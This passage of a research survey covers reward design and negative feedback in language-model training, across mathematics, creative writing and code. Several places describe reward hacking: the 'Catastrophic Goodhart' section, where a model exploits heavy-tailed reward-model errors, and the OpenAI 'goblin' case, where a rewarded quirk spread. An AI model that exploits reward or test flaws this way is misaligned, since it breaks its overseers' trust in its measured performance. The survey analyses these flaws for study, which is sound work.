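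The sigmoid did better even though it nearly ignores differences among very bad answers and concentrates on those close to the reference. This is some evidence against giving the worst outputs the most weight. Fu and colleagues caution that the sigmoid hardly improved the best result reached during training. It mainly kept the model from deteriorating afterwards, and its benefit was smaller with GRPO.

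Bounded rewards also protect against a problem that a KL penalty can miss. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, in which absurdly wrong scores are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 points to a meaningless output that the reference model produces once in a million times. If the trained model produces it 1% of the time, the average reward rises by 100 points, at a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.08. With a maximum reward of 1, the same change could add at most 0.01. In tests of two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, so this may not currently be a common problem.

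Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If scoring errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, a growing share of the outputs that pass do so because of errors as the threshold rises. The average quality of the outputs kept eventually falls back to that of the original model. Removal is therefore much safer with a low threshold that excludes only clear failures than with a high one.

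Flattening the reward also slows learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward hardly separates the outputs a model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so it rises as the variance shrinks.

If a reward is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for bad ones, its variance is 0.25 when half of the outputs are acceptable and about 0.01 when 99% are. The lower limit on further training time is roughly three times as high at 99% as at 50%. The reward also doesn't distinguish excellent outputs from barely acceptable ones, so at that point the developer has to raise the standard or start rewarding quality directly. Giving the most weight to avoiding bad outputs can therefore lead naturally to removing them before seeking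 the best ones.

### Making a fault override other merits

When a developer adds up scores for different qualities, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of being judged helpful enough and a 90% chance of being judged harmless enough, while answer B has a 99% chance on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness. Raw scores are usually log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and on that scale both answers total 4.4.

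Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the chance that an answer is good enough on both counts if the two judgements are independent. That chance is 81% for answer A and 45% for answer B, so training favours A by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues found that this method produced models with a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than a weighted sum of raw scores did. Training does not have to address one quality before the other, because a serious failure on either limits the total reward throughout.

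*Lucy* (2025), which describes a small model for searching the web, makes the condition absolute. In the first stage of training, the reward is

R = r · log( 1.001 + r · b )

where r is the reward for a correct answer and b is a combined score for formatting, tool use and similar behaviour. A wrong answer has r = 0 and earns nothing, however well the model formatted it or used its tools. If r is 1, a correct answer with b = 0 earns only 0.001, while one with b = 1 earns 0.69. Correctness is therefore necessary for a reward but worth almost nothing by itself.

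As with a rubric veto, no other merit can make up for a mistaken rejection.

### More weight for penalties in open-ended answers

In the mathematics and code experiments, weighting penalties more heavily than rewards mostly worked better. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on open-ended medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with a mixture of automatic scores, rewarding answers at or above the average for the prompt and penalising those below it. They concluded that penalties should have about five times the weight of rewards.

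That conclusion depends heavily on the measure of quality. The main comparison of the different weightings reports word overlap with a reference answer and a model's rating of the answer's relevance to that reference. Negative-only training did well on both measures, even without rewards. But a language model judging answer quality favored positive-only training, scoring it 0.783 on one of the two test sets, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.544 for negative-only training.

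Because the penalised answers were only below average, the result is also weak evidence about removing clear failures.

The best weighting may also change during training. Zeng and colleagues' method gives rewards more weight when the model's outputs become too random and less when they become too uniform. Tang and colleagues found that performance could collapse if they kept the extra weight on selected tokens for too long.

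### Experiments on training order

Few studies have directly tested whether penalties should come before rewards. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in three stages, each with a higher limit on answer length than the last. The table shows average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks and on four tests with distracting material in the prompt.

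| Stages 1 and 2 | Stage 3 | Ordinary tests | Tests with distractions | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | No training | 42.8% | 38.5% | 41.1% |
| Penalties and rewards | Penalties and rewards | 49.7% | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| Penalties only | Penalties and rewards | 50.5% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| Penalties only | Penalties only | 49.9% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| Penalties only | Penalties only, then an extra stage of rewards only | 50.2% | 47.8% | 49.2% |

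Starting with penalties alone gave the best overall result, 2.2 points ahead of using both signals throughout. Most of the advantage came from the tests with distractions. On the ordinary tests, the gain came from one benchmark of science and engineering questions, and the average on the other five was slightly lower.

Using penalties throughout gave most of the same improvement, so using fewer rewards may have mattered more than the order. Mu and colleagues would have needed to test rewards first and penalties later to separate the two explanations, but they didn't. Their model had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, so penalties weren't the first stage of its training after pretraining.

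Research on preference pairs offers indirect evidence about order. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted pairs by the difference between the two answers' ratings. DPO worked better when training started with the pairs whose ratings differed most than when the order was random. Using DPO on the closest pairs did harm, but fine-tuning the model on only the preferred answers from those pairs helped.

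The combined method applies DPO to clear pairs and then trains the model to imitate the better answers in close pairs, which resembles removing obvious faults before refining quality. With this method, LLaMA-3-8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 9.4% under ordinary DPO. But its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was lower, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%. Because each clear pair includes a preferred answer, the first stage taught the model what to do as well as what to avoid.

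The size of the gap between the two outputs in a pair can matter even without a particular order. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), training on 5,000 pairs with large gaps gave better results on most measures than training on the same number with small gaps. Pairs with large gaps are less sensitive to mistakes by the judge. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to image generators, starting with very different images and gradually adding closer pairs. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares four orders for language models, but all four start with simple prompts and clear pairs, so they don't test the opposite approach.

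Wrong answers with plausible reasoning may be more useful to penalise than obviously bad ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models learn better from these plausible answers, and trains a separate model to produce them. This fits the finding that near misses taught more than unrelated answers in multiple-choice tests. But answers that closely resemble good ones are also the hardest to reject correctly and carry the greatest risk of likelihood displacement.

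### Why a weak model needs demonstrations first

Penalties redistribute probability according to the model's existing knowledge, as Zhu and colleagues put it, so they help little if the model almost never produces a good answer. Under the removal formula, even with ideal removal, a model that starts with 30% good answers has to lose the worst 40% of its outputs to make good answers half of what remains, at a KL divergence of 0.5. If it starts with 0.1% good answers, it has to lose 99.8% of its outputs, at a KL divergence of 6.2.

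The weak model would also rarely get useful feedback. If 0.1% of its answers are good, about 98% of 16-answer groups contain no good answer. The model would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO or NOPO, and plain penalties could make it write garbled text, as happened with Qwen3-8B-Base.

Supervised fine-tuning on good examples avoids this problem because it raises the probability of good answers, even ones the model would never have produced. In the experiment with refined rubrics, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its win rate on general prompts from 5.2% to 35.9%. Reinforcement learning with the best rubrics reached 39.7%, so this model could already produce enough good answers to improve without demonstrations.

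Several methods therefore start with positive examples and use negative ones later. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's correct reasoning, partly to give it a good starting point, and then also trains it on incorrect reasoning. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) does something similar for questions about audio. When its fine-tuning data included solutions that start with a mistake and then correct it, the model's general reasoning got worse, apparently because it imitated the mistakes too. Saving these solutions for a later DPO stage worked better. That stage taught the model to prefer them to solutions with uncorrected mistakes.

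Penalties can become useful before the demonstrations have made the model excellent. If the demonstrations raise the share of good answers from 0.1% to 10%, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one good one rises from 1.6% to 81%.

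## Writing: removing faults and recognising quality

In mathematics, a solution with no errors in it is a good solution. Prose can be free of errors and still not be worth reading. Here are two invented paragraphs about the same man:

> My father repaired clocks for a living. He worked in the back room and took good care of his customers' property. When he died, my mother returned the clocks he hadn't finished. The house was much quieter afterwards.

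> My father repaired clocks. He repaired them at breakfast, he repaired them on Christmas Day, and he repaired one under the table at my sister's wedding. When he died there were thirty-one in the house, all ticking, and none of them was ours. My mother gave them back one at a time, until it was so quiet that she went out and bought a clock.

An editor with a list of faults would find nothing to mark in the plain version, which is clear, grammatical and free of clichés, but dull. The livelier version deliberately breaks a common rule by using "repaired" four times in two sentences. A penalty on repeated phrases, like the one Welleck and colleagues used, would push a model away from this repetition. Yet the repetition conveys how the man lived and prepares the reader for the silence at the end.

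Cheng's claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable outputs may be true here, since the plain version is acceptable. But no prohibition would lead a model to write about the mother buying a clock.

### Whether readers agree about bad writing

Removing bad outputs could still improve a model's writing if readers agree on which outputs are bad. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and sorted their answers into seven kinds of fault. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text was slop overall, and then marked these faults in it.

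The table shows how well the editors agreed on which texts contained each fault. The statistic, AC1, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Fault | What it covers | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | Too much or too little of a point of view | 0.73 |
| Density | Few ideas for the number of words | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation or sentence structure | 0.51 |
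| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the topic | 0.24 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic sentences | 0.15 |

The editors agreed most about facts and least about style, which fits the expectation that prohibitions work better for accuracy than for tone. Even the higher figures need some caution, because no fault scored above 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance among several judges. Shaib and colleagues consider AC1 more reliable here because the editors used the labels at different rates.

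The editors mostly agreed on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped with the other editor's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two judges) was between −0.12 and 0.11, and AC1 was between 0.07 and 0.21.

This weakens the premise that readers agree on what is bad, but doesn't refute it. The editors called about a third of the texts slop, and a yes-or-no verdict, like those of the NeurIPS committees, doesn't separate borderline cases from clear failures. Their verdicts weren't arbitrary, because texts with more marked passages were more likely to be called slop (a correlation of 0.63). A developer might therefore do better to have several editors count specific faults, and penalise only the texts with very high counts.

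The faults that mattered also depended on the type of text. Factual errors and poor structure best predicted the slop label for short answers, while for news articles the best predictors included tone, coherence and relevance.

Language models did poorly at the same task. Given the editors' guide, GPT-5 called only 8% of the texts slop. Humans had also called 38% of those texts slop, barely more than the share in the whole set. By comparison, when Qwen3-4B checked its own mathematics, 96% of its rejections were correct. Part of the problem is that no model can reliably predict verdicts the editors themselves disagree on. But GPT-5 also struggled to find the faulty passages, which the editors did agree on. When asked about one fault at a time, it highlighted on average only 3% of the text that the humans had marked.

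### How well judges recognise good writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories by Reddit users, with both stories in a pair written for the same prompt. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and kept only pairs with a clear gap in upvotes. The winning story also had to have been posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes.

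Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, picked the winner of a pair 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although this usually helps in mathematics.

The researchers also read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won or lost. Winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and many losers felt dry. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but this wasn't typical. The minimum of ten upvotes had probably removed most of the badly flawed stories, and faults explained little about the ranking of the rest.

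A model can judge Reddit stories well and still be a poor guide for training. The researchers had one of their reward models rank 64 new AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best to the one it ranked worst only 56.4% of the time.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their reward models on corrections instead of votes, using 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and similar faults. To test the best model, they generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. Nine experienced writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest.

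The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. Individual writers agreed with it 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart. As with the reward models that scored factual answers, large differences in quality were much easier to judge than small ones.

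Both groups of researchers tested their models on the same collections of writing, so the models can be compared. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge's choice matched the human preference. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Human text or AI text | AI draft or expert's edit | Two human writers | Answers rated by a crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on experts' edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
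| Trained on Reddit votes | 50.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 53.8 |
| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 |

The near-perfect score for telling human from AI text isn't good evidence of taste, because a program that only detects AI text did equally well. GPT-4o chose the AI text more than 90% of the time. In one example, a language model chose an AI-written restaurant scene over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

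Training on edits taught the model how faulty writing differs from corrected writing, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it didn't reliably give better human writing higher scores. Before using it to compare language models with prize-winning authors, they added 100 paragraphs by such authors to its training data, scored at the maximum of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, scored at 7.5. The retrained model gave the prize-winners a median of 8.9, and gave early 2025 language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when they worked from short prompts. Some of the prize-winners also had paragraphs in the training data, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

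A judge can't help train a model to write better stories if it can't tell good stories from bad ones. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories. Human readers gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A language model gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. If those identical scores were used as rewards in GRPO, they would provide no training signal.

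For the human-written stories, the language model's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with the readers' scores (0.01). Its highest correlation, 0.31, was for how elaborate a story was. Surprise was one of the qualities that won votes on Reddit, so the model failed to measure something that readers seem to value highly.

### How Antislop removes overused phrases

Overused phrases are easier to deal with than weak stories, because a program can find them by counting. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds these phrases, blocks them while a model writes, and then trains the model not to produce them.

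To find the phrases, the researchers had a model write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of each word or short phrase in the stories by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which leaves out small words such as "against", was about 1,200 times as common. The word "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models they analysed.

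A judge who reads stories one at a time can't detect that "flickered" is overused across many of them, because the word is fine in any one story.

The Antislop sampler scans the text as the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the first token of the phrase and multiplies that token's probability by

10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. It then draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely.

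Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay about tapestries. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and "mural" 0.05%. The sampler cuts "tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so the word stays. In a story where "pattern" would fit nearly as well, the same cut would almost always remove "tapestry".

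Simply banning tokens does far more damage. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning "cat" also bans every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, this approach reduced Gemma's writing score from 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering the score, but it cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a text would take roughly 3 to 25 times as long to write.

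Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) makes the change permanent, so that the model can write at full speed. Each training example stops just before an overused phrase, as in "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are several alternatives that the model already found plausible, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". If z(r) is the logit of the rejected token and z(c) that of a chosen one, the main part of the loss is

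w · log( 1 + e^(m − (z(c) − z(r))) )

averaged over the chosen tokens. The weight w shrinks to zero as the chosen token's lead approaches the margin m. With m at its default of 2, the push stops once an alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara". If four alternatives all reach that lead and no other name is likely, "Elara" ends up with a probability of about 3%.

Two more terms in the loss discourage changes to the logits. One lets the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change somewhat, while the other keeps those of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. FTPO combines positive and negative feedback because it specifies the replacements, whereas a plain penalty shifts most of the freed probability to tokens that were already likely.

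The researchers compared FTPO with DPO on the same token pairs, using Gemma-3-12B. Language models gave the two writing scores. The last column measures vocabulary variety, with the untrained model set to 100.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing score | Long-story score | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
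| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The limits on each update did much to preserve writing quality. When the researchers effectively switched off the margin, FTPO removed 98% of the listed phrases, but the writing score fell to 20 and the model began repeating single words. The method worked less well on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which was more prone to damage. The researchers therefore trained less of that model and removed only 66% of the phrases.

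Removing 90% of the overused phrases changed Gemma's writing score by only about one point. Either these phrases have little effect on quality, or the judge, GPT-5, misses them, as its poor results at detecting slop would suggest. Its rubric also mostly covered basics such as spelling, formatting and coherence, so a stable score mainly shows that the training did no harm. Paech and colleagues suggest repeating the quality measurements with human raters. Until then, it is unclear how much readers gain from the removal.

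### What replaces a suppressed phrase

When a model is prevented from using its most common cliché, it may overuse the next most common one instead. Paech and colleagues therefore offer extra rounds to find phrases that became overused after the first bans.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured this effect for character names, using 44,782 stories by 20 models. They calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If there are N characters and name i occurs cᵢ times, that chance is

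Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

Suppose 30 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 70 all have different names. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name is then 8.8%. If a ban on the name turns every Elara into a Lyra, the chance is still 8.8%. If the ban spreads the 30 characters evenly over six new names, the chance falls to 1.2%.

In the experiment, fixed lists of banned names shifted the repetition to new names. They also made the names less natural, more than halving the share that appeared in official name registers.

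Another method worked much better. The model wrote the story with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names and a probability for each. A program chose among the sets, favouring names that had been rare in earlier stories. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% on average. Most of the improvement came from asking the model for several options, which cut the chance by 89% even without tracking overused names. Tracking them brought the reduction to 95%.

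The bans in this experiment were instructions in a prompt, and a penalty during training may behave differently. After FTPO, Gemma's most overused words and phrases were closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's were. New clichés apparently didn't fully replace the old ones, perhaps because each training example included several alternatives.

### Where the tics come from

Penalising a phrase doesn't address why the model overuses it, but developers can sometimes find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. Its use increased further in later models.

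The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. Staff compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

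The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without that personality as with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the supervised fine-tuning data. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop, in which a rewarded model writes about goblins more often and later training teaches the model to imitate some of those answers.

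OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the company instructed its coding tool to avoid mentioning goblins instead. A penalty on "goblin" alone would probably have failed, because the same training had also made the model mention raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often. A filter on every animal would have removed too much, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

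The goblin case supports the safety argument for negative feedback, because rewarding a style produced a fault nobody wanted. It doesn't show that penalties would have been the best remedy, since OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the reward and the data.

Training by imitation, without any reward, doesn't reliably avoid tics either. Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 185,000 web documents and compared their output with human documents the models hadn't seen. The results depended on the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often when it is lower.

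| Text | At least three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human documents | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Imitation, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution fine-tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

At the lower temperature the text was repetitive, and at the higher one more than a third of the documents contained stray characters. No setting in between fixed both problems. Rosmine started from chat-trained models because the base models followed instructions poorly, and some of the repetitiveness may have come from the chat training.

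Rosmine's distribution fine-tuning aims to make a model's outputs as a group resemble human texts as a group, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats each example separately. A judge model chose text from a model trained this way over human text 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the best imitation-trained model. But the same judge chose GPT-5.4's text over human text 98% of the time, so its choices are weak evidence of quality. Rosmine sells the method as a service and hasn't published how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses negative feedback.

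Even a perfect match with human text would be a limited goal. A model that exactly matched the human text in its training data would avoid the worst habits of AI writing, but it would be as dull as an average web page.

### What prose without faults still lacks

Universal Prior's *On Slop*, an essay by a blogger who drafts with Claude, distinguishes bad thinking from the recognisable AI style and describes attempts to remove both. The blogger first asked a model to pick the best of five versions of a paragraph, and it picked one that was worse than the original. In the next attempt, a program counted telltale phrases, and several model critics each looked for one kind of faulty reasoning. A model then rewrote the flagged sentences, and the system threw out any edit that raised the phrase count.

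The blogger called the result "a bit flat" but better than the usual AI style. In a blind test on 40 paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the edited text to a model's unedited rewrite, and chose it over the human original about half the time. This is the most encouraging evidence for removing faults from prose, but it comes from one reader judging one kind of writing. The paragraphs explained ideas that a person had already worked out, so clarity may have been most of what they needed, while a short story needs more than clarity.

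In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the essayist Gwern treats slop as output that adds almost no information to its prompt, and uses images to show how to estimate the number of bits a person contributes by making choices. Picking one of four images contributes up to 2 bits, so ten rounds contribute up to 20. By this count, a typical blog illustration contains less than 10 bits of human choice. Gwern made another image using a prompt of about eight words, personalised settings, a style reference and repeated selection, and it contains up to 65 bits.

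By the same arithmetic, rejecting the worst half of a model's outputs contributes 1 bit, and rejecting the worst 90% contributes 3.3 bits. These figures are rough, and a bit that prevents a disaster may matter more than one that improves style. Still, they fit Gwern's conclusion that fixing defects would help a lot but leave an image "several bits away from being genuinely good for a specific need".

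Gwern also uses bad examples without training on them. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), a model suggests edits to a good text, and a person then shows it those edits as "anti-examples", or changes to avoid. In one case, the suggestions improved when the model had to work out why the earlier ones were bad before making new ones. The model had the good text alongside the rejected edits, so it had examples of what to aim for as well as what to avoid.

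### Averaged preferences and individual taste

In the Interconnects newsletter article *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that good writing needs a distinctive voice and that current training removes it. Companies train models to please the average user, which suppresses quirks, even though users disagree about what good writing is. They also train models to avoid strong opinions. Lambert thinks a company could make a model write much better by redesigning the later stages of training, but sees little commercial reason to do so. Lambert also finds plain prose more useful for most tasks.

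Training on average scores can favour a story that nobody loves. Suppose every reader gives one story 7 out of 10, while another gets 10 from half of the readers and 3 from the rest, for an average of 6.5. Training would favour the first story, but if each reader could have the story they preferred, the average would be 8.5.

Removing bad outputs first could make this worse. A rule that rejects any story half the readers dislike would remove a divisive story before anyone could reward it. Personal selection, as Gwern recommends, avoids the problem, but only if the model can still produce one.

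Models seem to lose much of that range. Mozo Quesada and colleagues review research on the causes, which include annotators' preference for familiar text and the preference training that follows. In one study they cite, after such training, all of a model's answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test. Training with penalties alone kept a model's answers varied in some of the mathematics experiments, but none of these writing experiments tried it.

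The Reddit stories show how easily a developer could mistake a matter of taste for a fault. Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted which story in a pair would win. Among the features that helped a story, detailed inner thoughts had the largest effect, and witty dialogue also helped. The strongest predictor overall was first-person narration that stays focused on the narrator, which counted against a story. A developer who treated the losing stories as bad outputs would teach a model to avoid a form that many great novels use.

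## Code style: what tests and style checkers can and cannot reject

Faults should be easier to remove from code than from prose, because software can find many coding faults automatically. But a program can work correctly and still be hard to maintain.

Code quality has roughly three layers. The most basic is whether the code works, which developers check with tests. The second is whether it follows stated rules. Formatters fix spacing and line breaks, linters flag untidy or suspicious patterns such as unused variables, and static analysers examine code without running it to find problems such as mismatched types or security flaws. The third is whether the code suits its project, with clear names, a sensible structure and no needless copies of existing code.

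### One function written three ways

Suppose an online shop needs a Python function that totals prices in pence and adds 20% value added tax (VAT). The shop's code already has an `add_vat` function for the tax.

An untidy version:

```python
import os
def basket_total(p):
    t=0
    for x in p: t=t+x
    return round(t*1.2)
```

A redundant version:

```python
def basket_total(prices: list[int]) -> int:
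    """Return the total price in pence, including VAT."""
    if not isinstance(prices, list):
        raise TypeError("prices must be a list")
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return round(total * 1.2)
```

A concise version:

```python
def basket_total(prices: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the total price in pence, including VAT."""
    return add_vat(sum(prices))
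```

All of them return 420 for prices of 100 and 250, and 0 for an empty basket, so they pass the same tests. A formatter would fix the spacing in the untidy version, a linter would flag the unused import, and a type checker could flag the missing type annotations. These tools would normally accept the redundant version.

A maintainer, who decides which changes go into a project, might still reject it because it contains a second copy of the tax rate. If the rate changes and someone updates only `add_vat`, basket totals will be wrong. The maintainer has to know that `add_vat` exists to see this problem. In a project without that function, the concise version would crash.

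*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a function that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for cutting up text that may contain emoji. The function passed all 26 test cases written by the project's developers, but it did not use an existing function for counting characters and included redundant checks on the types of its inputs.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

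That function came from a study of 18 tasks in two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting, linting or typing problems. Two had other quality problems, such as hard-to-read code, and one lacked part of the core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. Many of these faults were omissions or broken rules, which a checklist could catch.

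The reviewers in that study weren't the projects' maintainers. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

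After adjusting for that figure, METR found that the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these had poor style or didn't meet the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional errors too. The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually can.

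The reasons for rejection changed as Anthropic's models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many rejections were now for poor code quality alone instead of failed tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. Training that removed the worst failures first would produce this pattern, although the study didn't examine how Anthropic trained the models.

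*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents more recent results from a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote criteria for what they would merge. Failing any criterion marked as a blocker gives a score of zero, like a veto in a rubric, and meeting the other criteria adds points.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. No other model in the comparison scored above 28.6%. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September the leading system had reached 97%, on tests alone, on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's second study. Style explains only part of the gap between the two benchmarks, because Cognition also chose difficult tasks, kept the instructions short and included functional tests among the blockers.

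### How far each kind of rejection can be trusted

A failed test is usually good evidence of a fault, but tests can be wrong. Kadam's review describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found this problem in only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks where it was likely. Mistaken rejections will make up a larger share of failures as models improve.

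The reliability of a static analyser depends on the rule. It can easily confirm that an import is unused, but its security warnings are often guesses. Kadam cites a study in which a tool for C and C++ warned about 52% of the changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant. In another study, two analysers examined the same AI-written programs, and one flagged 28% to 46% of them while the other flagged 9% to 17%.

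Maintainers are inconsistent too. They rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. The sample had only 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. A project's standards may also have shifted since the merge. On average, the maintainers rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreement was probably about details.

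Suppose half of a model's changes are acceptable, and reviewers reject every bad change but also 32% of the acceptable ones. About a quarter of their rejections would be mistaken. A developer could reduce that share by penalising only changes that several reviewers reject, or only those rejected for a named defect.

METR's figure doesn't separate disagreements about defects from disagreements about design. The copy-editors who marked slop agreed most about facts and least about style, and code reviewers may behave similarly. Studies of automated judges suggest the same pattern. DeepSWE, a recent benchmark, uses hand-written correctness checks, and an independent judge disputed their results in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro, which uses tests inherited from the original projects. Carefully written tests can therefore make judgements of correctness very consistent. But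 in a study that Kadam reviews, the correlation between language models' readability scores and human ratings was just 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

### Universal rules, local habits and foresight

Not every fault that someone can reject is worth training away.

| What the judgement depends on | Example of a fault | What can detect it | Simplest remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nothing | An unused import | A linter | Run the linter on the finished code |
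| The project's rules | The wrong test framework | A checker or judge that has the project's rules | Put the rules in the prompt |
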